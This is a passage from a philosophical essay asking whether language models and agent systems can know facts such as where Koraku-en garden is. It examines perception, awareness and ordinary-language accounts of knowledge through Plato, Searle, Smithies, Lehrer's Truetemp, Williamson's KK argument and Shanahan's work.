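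The carried kittens lacked a skill. An enactivist needs a further premise to show that knowing facts, such as facts about gardens, also depends on perception and action. Piccinini and Hetherington's claim that knowing that something is so is a form of knowing how might supply it. Their account requires the knower to be able to ground her representation in the fact. She might equally do this with a search engine, though the requirement sounds as if it calls for perception and movement.

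### How far apart the two sides are

Yildirim and Paul's response in the same journal is subtitled "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge", which suggests that the argument is partly about whether the concept of knowledge may change. Paul says explicitly in a later paper that it should.

In their original article, Yildirim and Paul had already admitted the leap of faith from text to the world. They also said that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge "in the ordinary sense". So both sides could agree that a system with no worldly content knows nothing in that sense. They disagree about whether text could ever supply such content, and about whether the ability that remains without it should be called knowledge.

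### Plato on knowledge as perception

The idea that knowing depends on perceiving appears in Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which the young mathematician Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception. Socrates connects this with Protagoras's doctrine that things are, for each person, as they appear to that person. If a wind feels cold to one man and not to another, neither seems to be mistaken.

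Socrates then raises three objections to the proposal. We can hear people speak a foreign language and not know what they are saying. Someone who sees a thing and then shuts his eyes still remembers it, so he would both know it, because he remembers it, and not know it, because he no longer sees it. When a doctor and a patient disagree about whether a fever is coming, the doctor's opinion is better, however things appear to the patient.

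His final argument starts from the premise that each sense has its own objects, such as colours for sight and sounds for hearing. But we can also think that a colour and a sound both exist, that they differ, and that together they are two. We don't perceive existence, difference or number through any sense organ, so the mind must consider these by itself. Knowing something requires getting at the truth about it, which requires grasping that something *is* so. Perception alone doesn't grasp this, so perception isn't knowledge.

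The argument refutes the claim that knowing is just perceiving, but knowing might still require perception. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates gives an example that helps the modern sceptic. Jurors who hear a good speech about a robbery may come to a true belief about it, but he says that only an eyewitness could know what happened. If he is right, someone who has only read about Koraku-en doesn't know where it is, and neither does a chatbot. Few philosophers today would agree that the reader doesn't know.

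### Numbers, hearsay and colour

Mathematics is the oldest difficulty for the view that knowing requires perception. For example, there is no largest prime number. If we multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. Anyone who follows this proof knows something about infinitely many numbers without having seen or touched any of them. An enactivist can answer that people first learned about numbers by counting pebbles and fingers. That may well be how the capacity arises, but it is a claim about the knower's past, not about whether she perceives the fact that there is no largest prime.

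Testimony, which is learning from what others say or write, is a more ordinary difficulty for this view. We know our dates of birth because somebody told us, and we learned nearly everything we know about history and distant places the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker, as David Hume thought, or may trust her by default, as Thomas Reid thought, but both allowed that we learn a great deal this way.

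People blind from birth are an especially good test of this view, because they can be asked about things they could never have perceived. John Locke told of a blind man who said he finally understood scarlet, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, 2019) reports a more careful test, which compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and did further tasks on shape and texture.

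Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so the blind participants can't have got their knowledge mainly by memorizing descriptions. They seemed to infer how an animal looks from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. In a later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they explained why in similar ways.

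A person blind from birth may not know what yellow looks like, but she can know many facts about it, including some that require real understanding. So people can know about things they haven't perceived. This doesn't show that knowledge is possible without any perception, because other people had seen that bananas are yellow, and the blind participants could hear and touch and had handled fruit all their lives.

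A defender of the perception requirement could weaken it to say that somebody must have perceived the fact, or something from which it follows. But the printed guidebook also meets that condition if its author visited the garden. The defender could instead say that every knower must perceive *something*, because otherwise they couldn't understand what others tell them. This version is consistent with all the cases above, but they don't support it, because everyone in them, mathematicians included, can perceive. Until recently, there was no candidate knower without perception to test it on.

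### Whether training text is testimony

If a reader can learn from a guidebook where Koraku-en is, perhaps a network can too. Cappelen and Dever objected that a network in training doesn't yet understand English, so nobody can tell it anything. This is convincing for the start of training, but by the end the network has handled trillions of words, and the sentence about Koraku-en may come late. Children also learn facts and the words for them at the same time.

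A bigger problem seems to be how the network uses the sentence. A reader takes the guidebook to be telling her how things are, and she can refuse to believe it if she has reason to distrust it. The network is trained in the same way on guidebooks, novels and lies. It may learn that guidebooks and novels differ, since that helps it predict text, but prediction doesn't require it to accept what the guidebook says as true. Its training therefore seems closer to learning how people give testimony than to believing their testimony.

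The comparison with testimony works better after training. When an agent system bases its answer on a page it has retrieved from the garden's website, it is using a single source, which it can compare with others and set aside if they conflict. Someone who thinks testimony requires a mind will still not call this testimony, but using a source this way is much more like reading than training is.

### Whether a model's words refer

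Testimony also requires words that refer to something. If "Okayama" in a chatbot's answer doesn't refer to the city, the answer doesn't state where the garden is, even if the reader finds it useful.

Stevan Harnad described the grounding problem in 1990. A person with only a dictionary in an unknown language could look up word after word without ever learning what any of them refers to. *Language writ large* applies this problem to language models, which lack the sensorimotor grounding that people use to connect words with what they refer to. Millière and Buckner report that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller drew the stronger conclusion that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all.

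The best-known reply starts from Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers to whatever people first gave it to, and that later speakers inherit the reference through a chain of use. Someone who has picked up the name "Koraku-en" and wrongly thinks it is a temple is still talking about the garden, so her false belief is about the garden. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model belongs to our linguistic community.

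Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as others had, but it is unclear whether models have intentions. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, Steffen Koch holds that a model's design can take the place of such an intention, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns of past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement because she thinks even mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the requirement and concludes that models' outputs have no literal meaning, but allows that people can gain knowledge from them. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial.

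Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat language models as a cultural technology whose outputs inherit their meaning from human writing. They see a difficulty for this view in models' apparent ability to coin names for new things, such as parts of a picture a model has just made from typed characters, because the model could not have inherited those names from anyone. To explain this ability, they suggest that models may have beliefs and intentions after all, in the interpretationist's undemanding sense.

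Inherited reference seems to be enough for a fact about Koraku-en, and under Kripke's theory it is fairly easy to get. But it does little to show that the chatbot knows anything, because even the sentence in the printed guidebook refers to Okayama.

### What networks represent

Enactivists tend to distrust talk of inner representations. For everyone else, it matters a good deal whether a network trained on text represents the world or only the text. Millière and Buckner give two main conditions for a state inside the network to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, which researchers usually test with a probe, a simple program for reading the information off the network's activity. The network must also use the information, which researchers test by altering the state and checking whether the output changes to match.

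Suppose a chatbot says that Koraku-en, a garden in Okayama, is in Kyoto. If a probe finds that the chatbot's internal state encodes Kyoto, and shifting that state towards Okayama corrects the answer, this is some evidence that the chatbot had represented the garden's location wrongly, rather than picked the wrong word by chance.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geography of this sort by giving Llama 2 models the names of places. A linear probe could recover approximate latitudes and longitudes from the models' internal activations, so a network can form a rough map from text alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the network relies on it requires an intervention.

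Results with colour were weaker. Yildirim and Paul report that Abdou and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between how similarly language models represent colours and how similar those colours look to people. When Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave larger models a few examples from a single hue, such as red, the models generalised to the rest of the colour space better than chance. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better, but they still considered the weak match informative because colour has a simple structure and people write about it a lot.

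Games allow tighter control. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the earlier Othello work by training seven language models of different designs on sequences of moves. The models learned to represent the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99% on Yuan and Søgaard's measure. Different models learned very similar features, so the original result is unlikely to have been peculiar to one network. Yildirim and Paul's caveat still applies, however: every square in Othello has its own token, while ordinary language doesn't label the parts of the world so neatly.

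An experiment with planets came out the other way. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them well. They then trained it a little further to give the force acting on a planet. If it had represented what produces the orbits, its answers should have followed Newton's law, on which the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

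F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The formula that best fitted the network's answers looked nothing like this, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. It seemed the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

Like the traffic light example, this result supports Goddu and colleagues on one point, that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee any grasp of what lies behind the things predicted. But learning by prediction doesn't rule out such a grasp, because the Othello networks also learned that way. Vafa and colleagues' network was trained only on orbits, whereas a language model's training text contains Newton's law in plain words and many worked examples.

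These results would do little to persuade an enactivist, and she has a fair reason. A good map preserves a city's structure better than any network does, without knowing anything about the city. For a system to know something, its representation has to be *for* the system itself, so that the system can get things right or wrong. According to Millière and Buckner, many philosophers explain this by the representation's history. For example, a frog's inner state is about flies because natural selection kept it for detecting flies. Training on prediction seems to select only for getting text right, but Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on people's preferences can select internal states for tracking the world, because the people ranking answers care whether they are true. If that kind of selection is enough, a chatbot, unlike a map, could be mistaken about Okayama by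 a standard that applies to its own states.

### Cameras, robots and living bodies

Many chatbots now accept photographs, and an agent system could watch the garden through a webcam. If perception means only receiving reliable information about present surroundings, such a system perceives. It could also, in a limited sense, go and look, an ability that matters in Murray Shanahan's account of ordinary talk about belief.

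An enactivist would want more than a fixed camera, which rather resembles the gondola. A robot that moved and learned how its own movements changed what it saw would come much closer. *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* allows that a language model connected to a robot's controls "might count as making use of sensorimotor knowledge". If enactivism required only skilled movement, engineers could in principle meet that requirement.

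Thompson's example of the bacterium suggests that a language model couldn't come to know things by being given an ordinary robot body. Such a robot doesn't have to keep itself in existence, and nothing is good or bad for it in the way sugar is good for the bacterium. On this version of the view, knowing requires a living body, or at least an artificial system that maintains itself and can perish.

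It is hard to see why knowing a fact should require an active life in the world. A patient who is kept alive by machines and can move only her eyes still knows where the garden Koraku-en is. An enactivist can correctly point out that she was active in the past and that things still matter to her, but it is not clear that either explains her knowledge. Perhaps they explain why she cares about being right. That would be a good reason to say that a machine has no stake in the truth, but having a stake in the truth seems to be different from knowing it.

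### The verdict on the five holders

On this view, the person knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and none of the other four does. The guidebook and the database clearly don't, because they are tools like a map. The bare model clearly doesn't either, because it neither perceives nor acts. Goddu and colleagues would also deny that the chatbot knows it, however well it answers. Adding a camera would satisfy someone who requires only perception, and adding a robot's body might satisfy someone who also requires skilled movement, but neither would satisfy someone who requires a life in the world.

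A person who has only read about Koraku-en in a guidebook, and has never been to Japan, still knows where the garden is. Her connection with it is no more direct than the chatbot's, and both may have got the location from the same sentence. A defender of the view has to explain what perceiving other things, or being alive, adds when she reads that sentence. The most promising answer is that it lets her understand the sentence.

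## The view that knowing requires awareness

A person who reads in a guidebook that Koraku-en is in Okayama is normally conscious of what she is reading, and a chatbot probably isn't conscious of anything. Some philosophers think this is why she can know where the garden is and the chatbot can't. People who say that knowing requires awareness may mean any of three things:

1. a knower must be a phenomenally conscious being;
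2. it must be aware of the particular fact it knows; or
3. it must be aware that it knows this fact.

When she tells a friend where the garden is, she usually meets all three conditions. On the train home, thinking about dinner, she isn't aware of any fact about the garden, but she is still conscious and knows where it is. In a quiz she might answer "Okayama" and worry that she has mixed it up with another city. She would then be aware of the answer without being aware that she knows it. An argument for one of these conditions may therefore not support the others.

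### Blindsight and justification

Some people with damage to the visual cortex have a condition called blindsight. They have no visual experience in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter asks them to guess whether an X or an O is there, they are right in a high proportion of trials. They think they are only guessing, and their success surprises them.

Declan Smithies holds in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification* that such a patient has no more justification for believing that an X is there than for believing any other guess. Someone who sees the X does have justification, and Smithies thinks her conscious experience provides it.

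But a blindsight patient also doesn't use the information unless somebody prompts him, so he lacks access awareness of the X as well as experience of it. Real cases therefore can't show which of the two matters. Smithies turns instead to an imaginary patient of Ned Block's, the super-blindsighter, who forms beliefs about the X without prompting and acts on them, but still has no experience of it. Smithies thinks these beliefs are unjustified, because the patient has gained only confidence and a reliable habit. Smithies then adds a hyper-blindsighter, who also has reliable thoughts about his own unconscious visual states. He thinks these thoughts are unjustified too, and that they can't justify the patient's beliefs about the X.

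An obvious difficulty is that people are not conscious of most of what they know at any given moment. Someone may know that Henry VIII had six wives without having thought about it for years. Smithies answers that a belief is a disposition to make conscious judgements. He also holds that a person is justified in keeping a belief, even if she has forgotten her original evidence, unless she has reason to give it up. This covers the person who can't remember how she learned where Koraku-en is, but not a chatbot that never makes conscious judgements, because on his account the chatbot has no beliefs of the relevant kind to keep.

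Smithies gives a more theoretical argument in a blog post, *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*. He argues that a mental state can justify a belief only if the person is always in a position to know, by introspection, whether she is in that state. In his view, only conscious experiences, and beliefs understood as dispositions to conscious judgement, meet this condition, so nothing else can justify a belief.

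Smithies concludes that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without experience, could not know anything about the world. In a review of Smithies's 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Robert Howell objects that this underestimates zombies. Unlike a super-blindsighter, a zombie has inner states that do everything conscious experience does for us, such as making perceiving different from imagining. Howell asks why those states couldn't justify its beliefs. He suspects that when we imagine removing the experience, we also remove the functions it performed, and so picture a much simpler creature than a zombie.

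Howell's objection seems good, but it gives only limited support to the claim that a chatbot knows things, because a chatbot is nothing like a functional copy of a person. Somebody would have to show that the chatbot has states that play the same role as a person's. The opposing argument concerns justification, so it has no force against people who think reliability can replace justification in knowledge. It also relies heavily on our reactions to an imaginary super-blindsighter, and it offers little to persuade a reader who thinks he would soon come to know what was in front of him.

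### Searle's connection principle

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle (1992) reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of belief. A belief is always about a thing under some aspects and not others, and Searle calls this its "aspectual shape". A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O. Similarly, a woman may believe that Koraku-en is in Okayama without believing that the garden on her grandmother's postcard is there, even if the postcard shows Koraku-en.

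Searle's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every belief or desire has an aspectual shape.
2. No facts about behaviour or about neurons, described as such, amount to its having one aspectual shape rather than another. For example, anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O.
3. A man in a dreamless sleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, though nothing is going on in his brain except the activity of neurons.
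4. So his belief can have an aspectual shape only because those neurons are able to produce a conscious thought that has it.

Searle concludes from this that every unconscious belief or desire is in principle accessible to consciousness, which he calls the connection principle. Repression or brain damage may still block a state from becoming conscious, as Searle thinks happens in blindsight. But he holds that a machine with no capacity for consciousness has no beliefs, and that there would be no fact about whether it was seeking water or H₂O, whatever it said. If knowing requires believing, such a machine would also know nothing.

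Uriah Kriegel points out that Searle holds two theses. The first is that only a being capable of conscious thought can have beliefs. The second is that each unconscious belief must itself be able to become conscious. A creature might meet the first condition and not the second if it were conscious of some things but had beliefs it could never bring to mind.

A sleeping person is the usual counterexample to the claim that knowing requires awareness, because he still knows facts that he isn't aware of at the time. But he is capable of consciousness and can think about those facts when he wakes up, so the example doesn't show that something incapable of consciousness could know them. Defenders of the claim therefore have to weaken it to say that a knower must be *able* to become aware of the fact.

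In *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, Kirk Ludwig (1993) accepts the principle but rejects Searle's argument for it. Searle agrees that neural activity is enough to cause conscious thoughts and their aspectual shape. Ludwig asks why it shouldn't also be enough to give the sleeper's belief its aspectual shape, without reference to what the sleeper might think on waking. If Searle means only that facts about neurons don't logically entail an aspectual shape, the same is true of conscious thoughts. If he means that neurons can't cause an aspectual shape in a sleeper, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

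Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that potential consciousness is the only thing Searle can think of that would explain how a mental state represents something under one aspect rather than another. There are other candidates. A network might process the name "Koraku-en" and the description "the garden beside Okayama Castle" differently, and draw different conclusions from them. Perhaps representing one garden under two aspects is no more than a difference of this sort. Searle would deny this, but his argument doesn't rule it out.

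### Norman and Truetemp

Even a conscious person who believes something true may not know it if she has no idea why she believes it. Laurence BonJour's example is Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, and no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but as far as he can tell the belief came from nowhere. BonJour thinks Norman doesn't know where the President is, because it is irresponsible to accept a belief that one has no reason to trust. José Zalabardo replies in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that this argument relies on a highly questionable idea of what believing responsibly requires.

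Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is closer to a machine. A surgeon implants a tiny device in his head that measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of the result. Truetemp knows nothing about the device and accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. Lehrer thinks that when Truetemp correctly believes it is 104 degrees, he doesn't know that it is.

Like a chatbot, Truetemp is right because of a mechanism that other people built, and he can't trace a particular answer to its source. He can't say why he thinks it is 104 degrees, and a chatbot working from its weights alone can't look up which sentences in its training text led it to answer "Okayama".

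Truetemp and a chatbot differ in how much general information they have about the source of their answers. Truetemp has never heard of his device. A chatbot can usually tell a user that it is a language model trained on a great deal of text, and that such models are more reliable on famous places than on obscure ones. If it can use this information, it has some reason to trust its answer about Koraku-en. It would be circular to assume that the chatbot *knows* these things about itself, but it at least has the information, which Truetemp lacks.

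Truetemp also has reason to doubt his beliefs about the temperature. Alvin Plantinga replied to Lehrer that Truetemp presumably thinks he is made like other people, none of whom can sense the temperature so accurately, and that everyone he meets scoffs at his claim. People don't scoff at a chatbot for saying where a famous garden is. Its training text probably contains many warnings that chatbots make things up, but these give it more reason to doubt its answers about little-known gardens than its answer about this one.

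Another difference is that Truetemp's mind already worked before somebody added the device. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (2022) explains his failure to know through virtue epistemology, which requires a knower to reach the truth through her own intellectual abilities or good intellectual character. Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature come from neither. This is harder to say of a chatbot, because the training that led it to answer "Okayama" also gave it nearly every other ability it has. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer's story leaves out the long and difficult adaptation that real people go through when they acquire a new way of perceiving. Once readers take this into account, Truetemp's beliefs no longer seem so clearly unjustified.

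Truetemp is conscious and believes that it is 104 degrees, whereas people dispute whether a chatbot is conscious or believes anything. So even if Truetemp did know the temperature, a chatbot might know nothing. And if he doesn't know it because he has reason to doubt his strange thoughts, or because they don't come from his own abilities, those reasons may not apply to the chatbot.

People's reactions to Truetemp are also rather unstable. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people who had first read a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature than people who read about him first. His case helps identify what he might lack for knowledge, but it is weak evidence that he lacks anything.

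### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Albert, who correctly dates Queen Elizabeth's death while thinking that he is guessing, looks much like Norman. In Radford's original version he is a French Canadian called Jean, who insists that he knows no English history and then answers five out of ten questions correctly. Someone guessing dates at random would almost never be right. His success surprises him, and *Knowing That P Without Believing that P* recounts that he concludes he does know some English history.

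If Radford is right, a person can know something without being aware that he knows it. But the man in his example was awake and produced the date when asked, so the case doesn't show that a person can know something without being conscious or without the fact being available to him.

It is more tempting to say that Albert knows than that Norman does, even though Norman believes his own answer and Albert doesn't. Awareness can't explain this, because neither man is aware of any good reason for his answer. A better explanation is that Albert learned the date in an ordinary way and remembered it, while Norman's power is unlike any source of information we trust. If so, the strangeness of clairvoyance may bother people more than the fact that Norman doesn't know he has it.

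A chatbot gets its facts in a way more like Albert's than Norman's, because its answer about Koraku-en depends on text in which people stated where the garden is. This similarity doesn't settle whether training on that text counts as learning the fact.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa's distinction between two kinds of knowledge lets both sides be partly right. Animal knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a reliable ability. Reflective knowledge also requires some understanding of how one formed the belief and why that method is reliable. On a generous reading, Norman and Truetemp have animal knowledge but lack reflective knowledge. A dog can likewise know where its dinner is without understanding why its sense of smell is reliable.

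*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. It credits them with a kind of animal knowledge but denies that they have access to the reasons it is well founded. On this account, they reliably pass on what people have already worked out, but they will also reproduce any bad reasoning in their training text without noticing.

This compromise is attractive, but it may be wrong about both animal and reflective knowledge. A reliable ability to answer isn't enough for animal knowledge in Sosa's sense, which also requires belief. And chatbots may have some reflective knowledge, since they can give reasons for what they say. Asked how it can be sure about Koraku-en, a chatbot may mention the castle across the river. Such reasons count toward reflective knowledge only if they have something to do with why it gave the answer. People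 don't always meet that standard either. Someone who has known since childhood that Vienna is in Austria may be able to say little more than that everybody knows it.

### Knowing that one knows

The strictest requirement is that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Philosophers call this the KK principle. If Kp means that a person knows p, the principle is:

Kp → KKp

Timothy Williamson argues that it is false, and his argument needs only an ordinary case of imprecise eyesight. Suppose a visitor to the garden looks across the lawn at a pine that is exactly 600 centimetres tall. She can see that it isn't tiny, but she can't judge its height to the nearest centimetre. So if the tree were 1 centimetre tall, she wouldn't know that it wasn't 0 centimetres tall. If it were 2 centimetres tall, she wouldn't know that it wasn't 1, and so on for every height. She understands this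 about her own eyesight. Now suppose that the KK principle is true:

1. She knows that the tree is not 0 centimetres tall.
2. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows this.
3. She also knows that, if the tree were 1 centimetre tall, she would not know that it isn't 0 centimetres tall.
4. She can therefore deduce, and so come to know, that the tree is not 1 centimetre tall.

She can now use the same reasoning to rule out 2 centimetres, then 3. After 600 rounds she "knows" that the tree is not 600 centimetres tall. But the tree is 600 centimetres tall, and nobody can know something false. One of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson rejects the KK principle. One could instead deny that she gains knowledge from every deduction in such a long chain, or that she needs such a wide margin for error, but rejecting the principle seems easier to accept.

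Williamson extends this to what a person is in a position to know, so it doesn't help to say that she would know that she knew if she thought about it. He also argues that someone can know something even when her own evidence makes it almost certain that she doesn't. None of this shows that people are often ignorant of what they know. The argument requires the principle to fail only somewhere in the series of heights, so the visitor may still know that she knows where the garden is.

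The same kind of argument can be made against Smithies's premise that people are always in a position to know by introspection which justifying states they are in. He replies that the premise describes what people have justification to believe, and that their actual beliefs may fall short of this ideal. He doesn't require a knower to think about her own knowledge. Three-year-olds don't understand questions about whether they saw something, worked it out or heard it from someone, but he thinks it would be absurd to conclude that what they see can't justify their beliefs.

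### Which models each requirement excludes

If knowing requires consciousness, no current language model knows anything unless it is conscious. Most experts think current models probably aren't conscious, but Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness*, a book in draft in 2026, that the experts don't know. Anyone who accepts the requirement should therefore be about as unsure whether models know things as whether they are conscious. Searle's version requires only the capacity to be conscious. Models might meet that requirement more easily, but the capacity is no easier to detect than consciousness itself.

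The requirement that a knower be able to become aware of the fact excludes the same models if it means conscious awareness. If it means access awareness, in which the fact is available for report and reasoning, it excludes only some of them. A chatbot that can use the fact that Koraku-en is in Okayama to answer varied questions meets this requirement, but a small model that can only complete one sentence with "Okayama" does not. The same model may meet it for some facts and not others.

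At least if awareness means metacognition, researchers have to test whether a model is aware that it knows something, by checking whether its signs of confidence match what it can answer. There is some evidence that models can track what they have learned. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) found that large enough models could tell how much they knew about a topic.

Access awareness seems the easiest of these requirements to defend. It explains why a patient with blindsight doesn't seem to know what is in front of him, and it allows that young children know things and that a sleeper knows the capital of Colorado if he could use the fact once awake. A defender of phenomenal consciousness has to say what is still missing when a system can use a fact in every way a person can, and so far the answer relies mainly on intuitions about imaginary patients and zombies.

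### How the five holders fare

The printed guidebook meets none of these requirements. The database isn't conscious either. It can deliver its entry for Koraku-en to a user or another program, but it does little else with the entry, so it has access awareness only in a very weak sense. The bare model's information about the garden can affect the probabilities of many continuations. But until a program samples from those probabilities, the bare model doesn't report anything or control any action, so it is doubtful whether it has access awareness of the fact.

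The person knows that the garden is in Okayama even when she is asleep. If, like Albert, she gave the right answer but thought it was a guess, only someone who thinks she must be aware of her knowledge to have it would deny that she knew.

Smithies would have to deny that the chatbot knows where the garden is unless it is conscious, and Searle would deny it unless the chatbot is at least capable of being conscious. If access awareness is enough, a chatbot that can use the fact in a range of answers meets the requirement, though it might still not know for another reason, such as having no beliefs. If the chatbot must also be aware that it knows, someone would have to test whether it can tell which gardens it can locate and which it can't.

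## The view that "know" should stay close to its ordinary use

Reliability, perception and awareness are proposals about what knowing requires. Another question is when it is appropriate to use the word "know". Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who also writes on the philosophy of mind, addressed this question in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He urged people to be careful with words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" when they describe language models.

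### Bob and BOT

Shanahan imagines Alice asking Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice could reasonably say that both of them knew. Shanahan asks whether "know" means the same thing in both cases.

Bob understands that Alice is asking, and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look up the answer, ask somebody or try to work it out. BOT can do none of this. The software around it adds Alice's question to the end of a script in which a knowledgeable assistant answers a user, and the network continues the script. Shanahan thinks further training for conversation changes little, because the network still models which words are likely to come next, with a bias towards words that raters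 approve of. He seems to understate the change if raters approve of answers because they are true.

The network alone completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first completed sentence states a fact about the Moon and the second states a fact about a novel, but the network is predicting likely next words in both cases. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing which country is south of Rwanda. For example, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody could know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state anything.

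The example shows that these are different things, but a network could still have both. Shanahan adds that the network's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. Researchers can test that claim about how networks work, and his advice about words doesn't depend on it.

### Words and natures

In *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”*, Shanahan (2024) explains what he means when he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs. He means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing. Some readers took him to mean that a chatbot can't have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor. He rejects this reading and regrets having invited it. He dislikes philosophical claims about what a thing really *is*. For him,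 asking whether a model "really" knows something means asking whether we would still want to use the word once we understood better how the model works.

Other critics make the kind of claim that Shanahan avoids. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that the meaning of a text cannot matter to a language model, that chatbots have no knowledge, and even that, strictly speaking, they cannot make mistakes. If a network turned out to be sensitive to meaning or truth, Rehak's reasons would fail, but Shanahan could accept the discovery and relax his advice.

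### From the bare model to the robot

Shanahan arranges systems in a hierarchy, and he thinks that words like "belief" need fewer qualifications the higher one goes.

The bare model is at the bottom. Shanahan thinks it reasonable to speak of the knowledge *encoded* in it, as one might speak of the knowledge in an encyclopedia, but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because the idea of belief is tied to behaviour and the bare model does nothing by itself. If Alice said that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda, she would be speaking figuratively. The noun "knowledge" applies more widely than the verb "know". People say that a library contains a great deal of knowledge without inferring that it knows anything. In the same way, the guidebook, the database and the bare model can all contain the knowledge that Koraku-en is in Okayama without knowing it.

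Shanahan finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote a paper he has never heard of. This is much easier to say than a sentence about weights and strings, and it helps the colleague make sense of the conversation that follows, but he still considers it loose talk. A person asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can walk over, look into it and come back with the answer, which a simple chatbot can't do. Shanahan regards "belief" and related words as originally belonging to situations like this, in which someone finds something out and changes what she says and does.

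Each further step adds something the chatbot lacked in this scene. A model that accepts images can examine a photograph of the pot. In 2022 Shanahan worried that such a model might say "dog" only because the picture showed a kennel, since it had learned which words tend to go with which pictures. He thought talk of belief would be less problematic if a system formed hypotheses about an image, checked them, and learned from the ones that proved false. A model with tools can also retrieve web pages or run programs. At the last step, a model controls a robot, or an avatar in a virtual world, and can go over to the pot.

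Shanahan was stricter about robots in the earlier paper, where he advised people to be "just as cautious" about embodied systems as about disembodied ones. He had in mind SayCan, a robot that could do tasks such as clearing up a spill. Its language model rated how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge, while another part used the robot's sensors to estimate whether the action was possible. The robot then chose the action with the best combined score. The language model had learned from text alone, and the robot used language for little besides taking instructions and describing its actions. The two papers are consistent if a body reduces the need for caution only when a system's use of language is closely tied to what the body does.

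Shanahan holds that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise its beliefs in response to evidence from the world. Alice can do this. She can know that Burundi is south of Rwanda without visiting either country, and Shanahan doesn't claim otherwise. A chatbot can also respond to evidence from the world to some extent. If a user says that Koraku-en is closed today, the chatbot will suggest another way to spend the afternoon. This evidence comes from the world, although the chatbot gets it second-hand and can't check it. The chatbot seems to fall short of Shanahan's condition only by degree.

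### Agent systems and the pot

The agent systems of 2026 are well above a simple chatbot in this hierarchy, since they routinely search the web and run programs. Suppose a programmer asks an agent whether her program still crashes. The agent runs it, reads the error message and reports that it still crashes. This is very like the scene with the pot, because the agent looked, and what it found determined its answer. The programmer can run the program too, so they can both check the answer against the same thing. To find out where Koraku-en is, the agent can open a map or the garden's website, which is also how most people would check. But it can't tell whether the pot is full unless somebody gives it a camera. Saying that the agent "knows" may therefore be close to the word's ordinary use for questions about software but far from it for questions about a kitchen.

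Shanahan would still hesitate to say that an agent knows a fact it has checked. When Alice checks a fact on Wikipedia, he says, the change in her reflects her nature as a language-using animal who shares a world with others. Common evolutionary origins give people a good idea of what to expect from one another. For example, if Alice tells a friend that Bob knows where the garden is, the friend will expect Bob to still know tomorrow, and to object if someone gives him the wrong directions. An agent might check and find the right answer but have no record of it in the next session, so saying that it "knows" would lead the friend to expect too much.

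### Wittgenstein and the whole creature

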